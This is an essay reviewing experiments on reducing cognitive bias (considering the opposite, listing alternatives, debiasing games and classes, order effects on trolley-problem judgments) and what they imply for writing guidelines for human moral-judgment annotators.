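Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested the idea outside the laboratory, against anchoring, which had persisted despite every warning in the experiments with ID numbers. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and car dealers in Germany and asked an expert whether a dent was still worth repairing. The sixty experts were all men with more than five years in the trade. The experimenter gave the car's age and mileage, told half of them he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and the other half about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Then he asked what they thought the car was worth.

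Before that last question, the experimenter told half the experts that a friend had called the price too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and asked them, "What would you say argues against this price?"

Experts who did not get this question valued the car at an average of 3,563 marks after the high price and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Those who gave arguments valued it at 3,130 and 2,783. Their gap of 347 marks was two-thirds smaller and not clearly different from chance.

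Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether politeness could explain the result. A mechanic may not want to insult a customer's car, and the friend's remark gives him permission to name a lower price. But the low price also had less influence on the experts who were asked for arguments, and no one needs permission to tell a customer that his car is worth more than he thought. A second problem, which the researchers do not discuss, is that the friend's remark was an opinion about the price, and only the experts who were asked for arguments heard it. Some of them may have given different estimates because another person thought the price was wrong, and not because of the arguments they came up with. The researchers note that experts who gave more arguments against the high price made lower estimates, but this correlation was modest and just missed the usual threshold for significance.

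In their second experiment, 31 students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that his rival Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. Before each estimate, they said whether the chance was higher or lower than 20% or 80%. They believed a device like a wheel of fortune had picked this number. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it would not, and a third listed none. Scores are in standard deviations from the average answer to each question.

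| Arguments listed | After 80% | After 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| For the event | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Against the event | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

The arguments moved the estimates a good deal but did not significantly change the gap between the high and the low number. The gap in the last row looks smaller, but with about ten people in each group the difference could easily be chance. Listing arguments on one side produced a general shift, and it closes the gap only when each person argues against his own starting point, as the car experts did. For example, the figures are −0.26 for students who argued against the event after 80% and 0.12 for students who argued for it after 20%, so the gap slightly reversed.

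For moral labels, this would mean that asking annotators to argue against their first verdict reduces the bias in some cases but not in others. Suppose, with invented figures, that thinking of contrary reasons moves a wrongness score half a point towards the other end of a scale from 1 to 7. If a neutral wording gets a 3 and a loaded one a 5, annotators who read the neutral version think of reasons why the act is worse than it seemed, and those who read the loaded version think of excuses. The scores become 3.5 and 4.5, and the gap halves. But if the two wordings get a 5 and a 6, both groups think of excuses. The scores become 4.5 and 5.5, so everyone is more lenient but the gap stays the same. The instruction should therefore help most where the wording determines whether annotators judge an act wrong or acceptable. A researcher who tests it only on acts that almost everybody condemns would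 see the scores shift but no reduction in bias.

Mussweiler and colleagues think considering the opposite is easier than correcting by adjustment, because people don't need to know the direction or size of the influence. That is a fair description of the mental work, but in their first experiment the experimenter knew the direction and supplied it through the friend. They also warn in a footnote that someone who argues against a judgment that was never biased may make it worse.

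### Any plausible alternative

Moral scores often have no clear opposite. An annotator who calls an act wrong can consider that it was not wrong, but if another gives it a 4 out of 7, her score could be too high or too low. An experiment on explanations suggests that annotators do not have to consider the exact opposite.

People who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested how a second explanation changes this effect. They showed students the files of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, with each man's answers to a test of how much risk he liked to take. Both men had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the files supported no particular conclusion. Some students then wrote why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might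 make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. A further group explained one of these relationships, was reminded that it was "not the only possible relationship", and then explained another. The researchers analysed 307 students' answers.

On a 13-point scale, where higher scores meant that risk-takers do better, students who had explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who had explained only why risk-takers do worse averaged 5.9, and those who had explained only why they do better averaged 10.1. All six groups that had given two explanations averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, and none differed significantly from the students who had explained nothing. It did not matter whether the second explanation was the opposite of the first or merely different.

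At least three mechanisms could account for this. People may split the difference between the two explanations. They may become confused and pick the middle of the scale. Or they may realise that the matter is less predictable than it looked and start thinking of possibilities that nobody mentioned. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a recent review, still lists the first two as possible mechanisms. Either would make labels worse, because annotators who drift towards the middle will shrink the gap between their ratings of two wordings of the same case, but also the gap between their ratings of a trivial wrong and a grave one.

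Hirt and Markman's results favour the third account. If students had split the difference, those who explained "worse" and "no difference" would have given lower scores than those who explained "better" and "no difference", but they did not. If they had been confused, their scores would have been near the midpoint of 7 and their confidence would have dropped, but neither happened. When asked for their reasons, students who had explained two relationships mentioned more possible relationships than students who had explained one (1.6 on average against 1.3), and they mentioned relationships they had not been told to explain as often as those they had.

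In a second experiment, 548 students read about two high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and explained one or two possible results of their next game. Some explained two wins by the same team, one narrow and one convincing. They still remembered a larger share of facts favouring that team than students who had explained nothing, but their predictions were significantly less one-sided than those of students who had explained only a convincing Medway win. This makes it harder to believe that considering alternatives helps simply by bringing more contrary facts to mind. Noticing that the first explanation was only one of several may have helped instead. A third experiment found that it mattered how plausible people thought the alternative was, so an annotator asked to imagine a far-fetched reason for the landlord's rent increase will presumably give the same score as before.

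In the firefighter study, considering an alternative returned students to the view they would have held anyway, that risk-takers make somewhat better firefighters, although the two files showed no such link. It removed the influence the experimenters had just added but left the students' earlier belief in place. If annotators respond the same way, the method may undo the effect of a loaded verb without reducing a long-standing dislike of landlords.

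Asking annotators to consider the opposite can also conflict with a rule against adding facts. The easiest way to consider that a landlord who raised the rent was not greedy is to invent a broken boiler he had to replace, but annotators who do this are judging a different case. A guideline would have to ask for reasons that hold for the case as written, such as that the text doesn't include the size of the increase.

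### When reasons are hard to find

Earlier researchers had recommended countering hindsight bias by searching for reasons why things could have turned out otherwise, which reduced the bias without removing it. In 2002, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker's *When Debiasing Backfires* tested whether finding more such reasons would reduce it further.

The students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won, and others that the Gurkhas had. In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who knew the outcome tried to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won, and then estimated the chance of that happening. A comparison group who had not learned the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning. Students who had listed two ways gave the other side a 45% chance, which was not reliably different, and students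 who had tried to list ten gave it a 24% chance.

The second experiment, with 79 students, added people who knew the outcome and listed nothing. They judged that the outcome had been 58% likely, against 48% in the group that did not know it. People who listed two ways it could have gone differently put it at 54%, and those who tried to list ten put it at 68%. Trying to list ten therefore made the hindsight bias about twice as large as listing nothing did.

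Sanna and colleagues attribute this to the feeling of effort. Someone who struggles to think of a seventh way the Gurkhas could have won concludes that there cannot have been many. The students found it harder to list ten thoughts than two, and those who reported more difficulty thought the actual result more likely. Schwarz (2007) reviews other evidence that people draw conclusions from how easily things come to mind as well as from what comes to mind. In a 1991 experiment, people who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. The pattern reversed when participants could blame the difficulty on distracting music.

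In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, students listed four or twelve ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve again made the bias worse, unless the students attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge.

This seems to conflict with the result for the car experts, whose estimates were further from the high price when they gave more arguments. But the students had a quota to fill, while the experts stopped when they ran out of arguments, after an average of 2.7 against the high price and 1.3 against the low one. The number each expert gave therefore probably reflected how many came easily.

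In the second experiment, the students who listed two ways were not significantly less biased than those who listed none, so the backfire does not show that short lists work. With about 20 people each, the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, conclude from the wider literature that considering alternative causes can reduce the bias. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence against asking for ten reasons than it is in favor of asking for two.

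When an annotator struggles to find reasons against her moral verdict, the difficulty can be a sensible guide or a misleading one. If she cannot find a single reason why torturing a child for fun might be acceptable, she is right to take this as a sign that there isn't one. But if a guideline demands five reasons on every case, she will also struggle with a case about breaking a promise to a dying friend, where there may be two good reasons and three poor ones. She could then become surer of her first verdict because the guideline asked for five. Outcome labels carry the same risk. An annotator asked for ten ways a patient could have survived a doctor's gamble may struggle to list them and conclude that the death was inevitable and the doctor reckless.

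### Weaker results with brief instructions

Researchers have also tried instructions short enough to fit in a guideline. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of confirmation bias in police investigations, 293 people rated the guilt of a suspect who was in fact innocent. The researchers encouraged some to concentrate on the evidence instead of the suspect, some to try to prove their own belief false, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the ratings more accurate. Inattention probably doesn't explain the result, since more than 95% of participants passed the attention checks and most passed the manipulation checks. The researchers think the instructions were probably too brief to disrupt the bias, and that demanding instructions may even make people rely on intuition by adding to their mental load.

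In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, a study of how buyers rate suppliers, people who considered the opposite after a high anchor lowered their cost score from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated chance of using the supplier again from 74% to 68%. Their service score hardly changed. Both drops are shaky results, because they pass the usual significance threshold only in a one-sided test and would narrowly miss it in the ordinary two-sided test.

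The results may differ from those of the earlier studies partly because people had less to do. The car experts had to say what was wrong with one particular price, and the firefighter students wrote out a complete second explanation. The people judging the suspect were given a general strategy and could decide how to follow it. A person can agree that she ought to look for evidence against her view, look briefly, and find none. A sentence in a guideline that annotators read once, before 200 cases, is likely to have an effect closer to that in the police study.

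Asking annotators to write contrary reasons raises the cost of labeling. If each reason takes 20 seconds, writing one for each of 200 cases adds over an hour. A project could avoid most of this extra time by asking for reasons only on cases where the first few annotators disagree, which is also where the wording is most likely to matter.

### Choosing a wording

Some candidate wordings for a guideline have a direct test behind them, although none of the tests below used moral verdicts.

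| Instruction | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Be as fair and unbiased as possible | Lord and colleagues | Corrected less than considering the opposite |
| Would you have rated this the same if the results had favoured the other side? | Lord and colleagues | Corrected more than asking for fairness |
| What argues against this price? | Mussweiler and colleagues | Reduced the gap between anchors by two-thirds |
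| Explain a different possibility | Hirt and Markman | Removed the effect of the first explanation |
| List two ways it could have gone differently | Sanna and colleagues | No significant reduction in bias |
| List ten ways | Sanna and colleagues | Increased the bias |
| Try to prove your own belief false | *What happened and what proves you wrong?* | No gain in accuracy |

The instruction "Be objective" is the easiest to write and has the least to recommend it. A guideline writer can keep it for other reasons, such as telling annotators that the project takes fairness seriously, without expecting it to change the labels much.

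An instruction similar to "List one reason you might be wrong" worked in an experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, which Mussweiler and colleagues describe. People compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The digits swayed the estimates of people who gave no reason, or one reason that agreed with the digits, but not of people who gave one reason against them. Those reasons were about the election, whereas an annotator asked in general why she might be wrong can answer that she is tired or that morality is subjective, and neither answer bears on the case. "Give one reason, from the case as written, why a sensible person might reach a different verdict" would be closer to the instructions that have worked.

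The question from the 1984 study is the most interesting one for moral work, because an annotator who asks it is running a paired-frame test in her head. But "Would you judge the same if the facts favoured the other side?" needs changing first, since a moral verdict usually ought to depend on the facts on each side. The annotator should instead change something that ought not to matter, and ask whether she would give the same score if the landlord's sister had told the story, or if the text had said "raised" instead of "squeezed". This works only if she can guess which feature is biasing her score. To check for the effect of case order, she would have to imagine not having read the previous case, and people who had seen the answers to Fischhoff's quiz questions failed at a similar task. None of these studies tested the question in this altered form.

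Some instructions ask people to think of opposing arguments, while others supply them. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, some people were given one example and had to write at least three arguments for the opposite of what an invented study had claimed. Others read three ready-made arguments and spent time considering them. Ready-made arguments spare people the difficulty of thinking of their own, but in moral labelling the project would have to write them, and whoever chose them would be steering the verdicts. Annotators could also reflect on other ways of describing the case, as Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked philosophers to do, or answer just the question "could you be wrong?", which *Could you be wrong* (2025) put to language models.

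Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe advice on scientific reasoning that tells people to set out plausible alternatives and then look for evidence that distinguishes them. A more demanding version of the consider-the-opposite instruction would apply this advice to labeling. An annotator would write down two possible verdicts and name the fact in the case that decides between them. If she can only point to an adjective in the description, she has found for herself that the wording biased her verdict.

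Whichever version a project chooses, the written reasons are worth reading. Hirt and Markman complained that most experiments in this field had recorded only people's final judgments, so nobody could tell what the instruction had made them think about. Annotators who write "none" 200 times, or paste in the same sentence each time, have not considered the opposite. If their labels show the same bias as before, the project still doesn't know whether considering it would have helped.

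## Training games and videos with lasting effects

Someone who reads "consider the opposite" once in a guideline has to work out alone how to follow it. Training lets her practise with feedback from a teacher or a computer. Early training, which Fischhoff reviewed, had poor results, so many researchers tried changing incentives or the way choices are presented instead. Interest in training revived when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for games and videos about biases. In 2005 a government inquiry had found that American analysts discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because they were already convinced that it did.

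### What a trainee does

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two of these games and two videos. In the game *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a neighbour who has disappeared and tries to clear her of a crime. On each of three levels, the player makes decisions from limited evidence, such as how to test a hunch or interpret another character's behaviour. The designers set up these decisions so that a biased player makes recognisable mistakes.

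At the end of each level, experts define the biases and give examples of people who showed them. The player rates how biased she thinks she was, which may reveal a bias blind spot, and then finds out how biased her decisions were. She learns strategies for avoiding each bias, tries them on practice problems, and finds out immediately whether her answers were right.

The game uses several kinds of problem to teach people about confirmation bias. One is Peter Wason's card puzzle, in which the player decides which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people turn over the vowel and the even number. They should turn over the odd number instead of the even one, because a vowel on its back would break the rule and nothing on the back of the even number could. In another problem, someone has baked a good cake using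 honey, margarine and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the player has to find out whether the honey made the difference. The right test is to bake it again with sugar, keeping the margarine and brown flour. The player also practises on the kind of personality problem that Lord and colleagues used, and learns to ask a supposed extravert questions that would show if he was an introvert.

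The video lasts 30 minutes. A narrator defines the same biases, actors demonstrate them in short scenes, and the narrator suggests ways to avoid them. Viewers make no decisions and get no feedback, so the video is much like a good annotation guideline on film. The game takes about an hour and also teaches some rules of logic and statistics that the video leaves out. If players improve more than viewers, the reason may be the feedback or the extra half hour of training.

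### How much the bias fell

In two experiments in Pittsburgh, Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to a training game or video. The first experiment, with 243 people, covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their situation). The second, with 238 people, covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and projection (assuming others think and feel as you do).

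Participants took a test of the three biases before the training, a second straight afterwards and a third online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. About a fifth didn't take the last test. Scores ran from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that every answer was biased. The table shows how far the overall bias score fell from the first test.

| | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
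|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (later = 8 weeks) | 46.25% | 34.76% | 18.60% | 20.10% |
| Second experiment (later = 12 weeks) | 31.94% | 23.57% | 25.70% | 19.20% |

The game did better than the video at every point, although the difference at twelve weeks narrowly missed statistical significance. Its advantage varied by bias. For confirmation bias, the effect size (the change relative to how much people vary) was 1.09 just after the game and 0.58 eight weeks later, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for the video. For anchoring, the game was no better than the video.

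The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, the viewers' scores on this test rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, and the players' from 36 to 59. The pattern was the same in the second experiment. Just after the training, people who had watched the video knew more about biases than people who had played the game, but were more biased. A project that quizzes its annotators on a passage about bias can find out whether they read it, but can't tell from the quiz whether their labels will improve.

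### What practice alone can do

Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group. Everyone played a game or watched a video, so some of the fall shown in the table might have happened without either, because people who have already done one set of puzzles may do better on the next. The researchers rotated three versions of each test among the participants, so an easy version can't explain the improvement, but the rotation doesn't remove the effect of practice.

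*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a review of how long debiasing lasts and how far it spreads, describes two experiments by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched a video unrelated to biases. Eight weeks later these people were less biased than they had been just after watching it, presumably because they had already taken the tests, though they improved less than people who had played the games. The Pittsburgh comparison between game and video is still fair, since both groups took the same tests, but the percentages in the table probably overstate what the training added.

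Two other problems weaken the Pittsburgh results. Answers to the anchoring questions did not correlate well with one another, which suggests that the questions weren't all measuring the same thing, and Korteling and colleagues dismiss the anchoring results as meaningless for that reason. Several of the researchers had also helped make the games they tested. The sponsor had outsiders check the analysis, which guards against statistical errors but not against a test that happens to suit the game.

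The lack of an untrained group matters more in the study of national risk analysts. Heerma van Voss and colleagues trained 71 analysts, more than half of those in one European country, at the conference that closed its national risk assessment, and gave the same training to 118 master's students. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a scripted lecture on biases and a group exercise using the racing team case. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed questionnaires both just before and just after the training. The questionnaires used card problems and cause-finding problems like those in the game, some of them about floods, terrorism and nuclear safety.

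Confirmation bias fell by about the same amount in both groups but did not disappear. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average never dropped below 0.35 for the analysts or 0.45 for the students. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start. This was also true on problems unrelated to risk, which surprised the researchers.

Every participant had the training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement it caused. People answered a second set of similar questions soon after the first, and they may have tried to show the lecturer that they had understood his points about confirmation bias. As the researchers expected, people who began with more bias improved more, but this also happens when people retake an imperfect test without training, because some of the worst first scores are due to bad luck. A comparison group that took both questionnaires with an unrelated lecture in between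 would have settled most of these questions. The study also had no later test, so it is not evidence of a lasting effect.

### A case that nobody connected with the training

People may apply what they learned in training only when something reminds them that they are being tested for bias. After training, labelers will soon be working alone through a queue of cases with no such reminder.

*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) explains how the researchers removed the reminders in the racing-team study. A business school in Paris offered 318 graduate students a free session with the Terry Hughes game, described as a way to improve their managerial decisions, and all but two accepted. They signed up for sessions spread over twenty days and played for 80 to 100 minutes. Their ordinary courses included the racing case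 during the same period, unannounced and with different teachers, and nobody mentioned the game. When they got the case, some students had already played the game and others had not.

The case includes two graphs, one showing the temperatures at which engines failed and the other the temperatures of races without a failure. The failures alone show no clear pattern. Only a student who compares the two graphs can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. The story and the prize money favour racing, so a student who starts out wanting to race and looks for evidence to support that choice will probably stop after the first graph.

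After the researchers left out 26 students who might have known the case, 72.2% of the 108 untrained students wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. If the training caused the difference, it changed about one decision for every seven or eight students who played.

The manuscript reports that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the abstract that Sellier and colleagues published in the journal gives 19%, which fits the percentages. Korteling and colleagues then took the 19% to mean that about a fifth of the students had shown transfer, which they considered too few to count as a substantial effect. But the figure means that the share who raced was 19% lower among trained students, a difference of 13 percentage points.

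A more serious problem is that the students chose their own sessions. The trained students did better on a short test of whether people check an answer that seems obvious, averaging 2.44 out of 3 compared with 2.18 for the untrained students. More reflective students may have signed up earlier, or the game may have made them more reflective. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for this test, grades, work experience and other differences. They also did a separate comparison of students who had played within a few days before or after the case, since these students should be more alike. Among those who played within one day of the case, 50% of the trained students raced, compared with 86% of the untrained students. The gap is large, but this subsample had only 50 students, and the percentages imply that 14 of them were untrained, of whom 12 raced.

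Evidence on how long the effect lasted is limited. Of the students who had played at most 11 days before the case, 57% raced, compared with 63% of those who had played six or seven weeks before. The difference was not significant, and the researchers concluded that the effect had not weakened. But the second group had only 57 students, so its 63% is not clearly different from the 72% of untrained students either, and the effect could also have largely worn off.

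### Less biased or more cautious

In the racing case, the unbiased choice was also the cautious one. The game could therefore have led more students to withdraw just by making them more cautious, without reducing their confirmation bias. To check for this, Sellier and colleagues controlled for how confident students were, and the effect of the training stayed significant, though only just. But a person's confidence in her decision is not a very good measure of how much risk she is willing to take. A better check would have been a second version of the case, in which the story favoured withdrawing and the data favoured racing.

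In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 versus 2.07 on average), but not significantly more against it (1.23 versus 1.08). They seem to have built a weaker case for their first idea, whereas people given consider-the-opposite instructions are meant to build a stronger case for the alternative. However, the researchers note that students may have chosen first and found their reasons afterwards.

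Korteling and colleagues suspect that the game taught the students a rule for testing hypotheses, which is to look for evidence that would prove you wrong. They think it may not have changed the wider tendency to read and remember things in a way that suits one's beliefs. If so, the rule was still worth learning for the racing case. It would be less help to an annotator who has decided that a landlord is greedy and hears greed in his next remark, because she doesn't think of herself as testing a hypothesis when she reads it.

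A study of a university course has a better check for general shifts. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students who took a semester of critical thinking with 284 who took other philosophy courses. The class taught five rules, such as not to infer a cause from a correlation alone and not to count money already lost as a reason to carry on. Each rule started with an easy case. Most students agree, for example, that getting a spot the day after eating a chocolate bar does not show that chocolate causes acne. After committing to the rule and learning a rhyme for it ("Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls"), students spent the rest of the semester on harder problems where they might not notice that it applied. A student who dismissed the chocolate argument might still accept an equally weak one about capital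 punishment if she liked the conclusion, and the teacher would then remind her of the easy case.

The researchers gave the students short arguments and asked how much reason each one gave to accept its conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one, Moldova passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. They also included two arguments that broke none of the rules. If the class had only taught students to doubt everything, the ratings of these sound arguments would have dropped as well.

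| Argument | Critical thinking, before | Critical thinking, after | Other courses, before | Other courses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound: carries on because of past costs | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 |
| Unsound: infers a cause from a correlation | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Sound: about a cause | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.15 | 4.24 |
| Sound: about what to do | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.17 | 6.12 |

The ratings of the sound arguments hardly changed, though they fell a little among the trained students. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the class may have made some students more critical of good arguments too. A labelling project could copy the method by mixing neutrally worded cases with the loaded ones and checking whether training also changes the scores of the neutral cases.

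Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions. The trained students still rated the argument about past costs 1.86, compared with 4.17 among the others. Their rating of the faulty causal argument had gone back up from 2.32 to 3.39, but was still well below the other students' 4.98. This is by far the longest follow-up among these studies, although only 28 of the 94 had taken the class. Students had also chosen their own courses, one of the researchers taught the class, and each bias was tested with a single question in a format the students had seen before.

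### What the randomised trials add up to

Individual studies of training often show large effects, but the average across many studies is more modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The 41 studies that could be combined gave an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations in favour of training (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student is less biased than about 60% of untrained students. The effect sizes of around 1 in the Pittsburgh experiments compare people with themselves before the training, so they are not on the same scale.

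Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had a high or unclear risk of distorted results because of how researchers ran it. They also found some risk of publication bias, which occurs when trials that found no effect go unpublished.

The University of Queensland (2025) quotes Michael Noetel, a member of the team, as saying that hands-on practice and feedback do more than lessons that only explain what bias is. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the project, the team adds that educational games did better than lectures, and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. The abstract of the meta-analysis is more cautious and calls for more research into which teaching methods are best. That caution seems right, because trials that use games can differ from trials that use lectures in many other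 ways, such as how long the teaching takes.

Their results for particular biases are harder to reconcile with the studies of games. According to the post, confirmation bias was almost impossible to shift, yet it fell in Pittsburgh and among the risk analysts, and the business students seem to have overcome some of it. The meta-analysis also lists representativeness among the biases that seemed difficult to overcome, but in Pittsburgh it showed the largest effects, 1.51 for the game and 1.80 for the video just after training. Practice may explain part of the difference, since neither the Pittsburgh experiments nor the study of analysts had an untrained group for comparison. The tests may also have resembled the training more closely. Confirmation bias covers many habits, and a person can learn which card to turn over in a reasoning puzzle without becoming readier to change her mind about politics.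 Annotators' existing beliefs about landlords or doctors are more like political beliefs than answers to a card puzzle, so the pessimistic result is probably the better guide for them.

Other trials of games also had mixed results. In the studies that Korteling and colleagues review, games usually worked better than videos, and playing twice often helped more than playing once. But in one experiment a game did not reduce the bias blind spot, and in another a game was no better than a slideshow. In one of Rhodes and colleagues' experiments, the games no longer worked better than a related video after twelve weeks.

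Short videos would be the easiest kind of training to add to an annotation project. Stoycheff's *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention* reports a randomised experiment with 1,038 teachers and learners, covering 21 biases. Everyone watched a scene that invited a biased judgment, and half then saw a further segment with information that changed how the scene looked. The segment reduced biased decisions by 0.51 standard deviations among teachers but only 0.11 among learners, and it helped learners only when the subtitles were in their own language. The language result matters for projects that hire annotators in many countries and write their guidelines in English.

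The extra segment also added facts, so a viewer who changed her mind may have been responding to new information, which an annotator would not get. Teachers, though not learners, were also less biased on unrelated tasks afterwards, which is better evidence that an effect carried over.

### How far the effects spread

Korteling and colleagues counted a study as a test of transfer only if it measured real behaviour, without people knowing, in a setting and on a kind of problem different from those in the training. To count as a test of lasting effects, a study had to test people at least two weeks after the training. Of 52 articles, only 12 met either standard. All 12 tested whether effects lasted, none for longer than twelve weeks, and only the study of the business students tested transfer. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially helps people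 in real life. They also favour a theory that many biases are built into the way the brain processes information. That theory would predict that training fails, but studies are scarce whether or not the theory is right.

Weaker kinds of transfer have more support. Morewedge and colleagues tested six kinds of confirmation-bias problem, but their game taught only three of them. Just after playing, people had improved about equally on the taught and untaught kinds, with effect sizes of 0.78 and 0.79. Eight weeks later, the effect was 0.24 for the taught kinds and 0.65 for the untaught ones. This supports transfer, but it is odd that the gains lasted better on the untaught kinds, and practice on the tests may have contributed. The students in the critical thinking class applied their rules to new topics, but not to a new kind of test.

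Most of the tasks used to score people in these studies have agreed right answers. Logic determines which card to turn over, the two graphs show that the engine will fail, and money already lost is no reason to carry on. The main exception is the bias blind spot, since someone who thinks she is less biased than average could be right. The training feedback also depends on agreed answers, which disputed moral cases don't have.

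Training in moral labelling would also have to cover different biases from those most often studied. Of the 17 experiments in the 12 articles that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, ten covered confirmation bias, ten the bias blind spot and ten the fundamental attribution error. Only one, by Aczel and colleagues, covered the framing effect and outcome bias, and none covered omission bias or order effects. Aczel and colleagues taught 154 people either what various biases are or how to recognise the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, neither kind of training had a significant effect on any single bias.

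## What these methods do to moral judgments

Unlike a card puzzle or the racing case, the trolley problem has no agreed answer. A runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody acts. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the two acts differ morally, and experimenters have used the two cases to test whether training and reflection make moral judgments more stable.

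### Order effects among philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) gave both kinds of case to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which came first. About 280 participants had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, according to Cushman and Greene (2011). Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group that rated the two acts the same.

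| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

Most people condemn pushing the man whichever case they see first, but their judgment of Switch depends more on the order. Those who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match, while those who see Switch first often accept it. The philosophers' judgments were no more stable than other people's, and the differences between the groups were well within chance. Pairs about moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl) and about omissions (snatching a drowning man's life vest and failing to offer him one) produced similar results.

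At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, a principle on which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. It is the standard justification for treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of the moral luck pair favoured the same answer as the order of Push and Switch, the figures were 70% and 28%. He suspects that the order influenced some philosophers' verdicts and that they then chose a principle to fit.

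This would make written reasons less useful for catching biased labels. An annotator who gave Switch a lower score because it came after Push could sincerely explain that killing as a means and killing as a side effect are equally wrong. Her reason would match her score, so a reviewer would not notice the bias.

### Asking people to reflect

In their next study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to remove the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked a random half to weigh the arguments for and against the position that first attracted them, and to consider how they might respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. This half also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering,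 with the text still on the screen. The other half got no special instructions.

The instruction resembles one that an annotation guideline might contain. It asks people to consider the opposite and to run a paired-frame test in their heads.

Every participant judged Switch and one other case. Half judged Push, and the rest judged a new case, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the boxcar's path. Drop, like Push, uses a death as a means, but nobody touches the victim.

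Every participant also made choices about two disasters, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. In one disaster, a disease will kill 800 people unless a government acts. Program A saves 200 people for certain. Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programs in terms of how many people would die. People usually prefer the safe program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

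The order of the trolley cases again affected the ratings. On a scale where 1 is extremely good, 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The ratings for Push and Drop changed less. A project that converted such scores into "acceptable" or "wrong" could give the same act opposite labels depending on the order of the cases.

The wording of the disasters had a larger effect. For the first disaster they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths, compared with 32% when they read about lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Answers about the second disaster moved towards those given under the opposite wording, as if people had anchored on their first choice.

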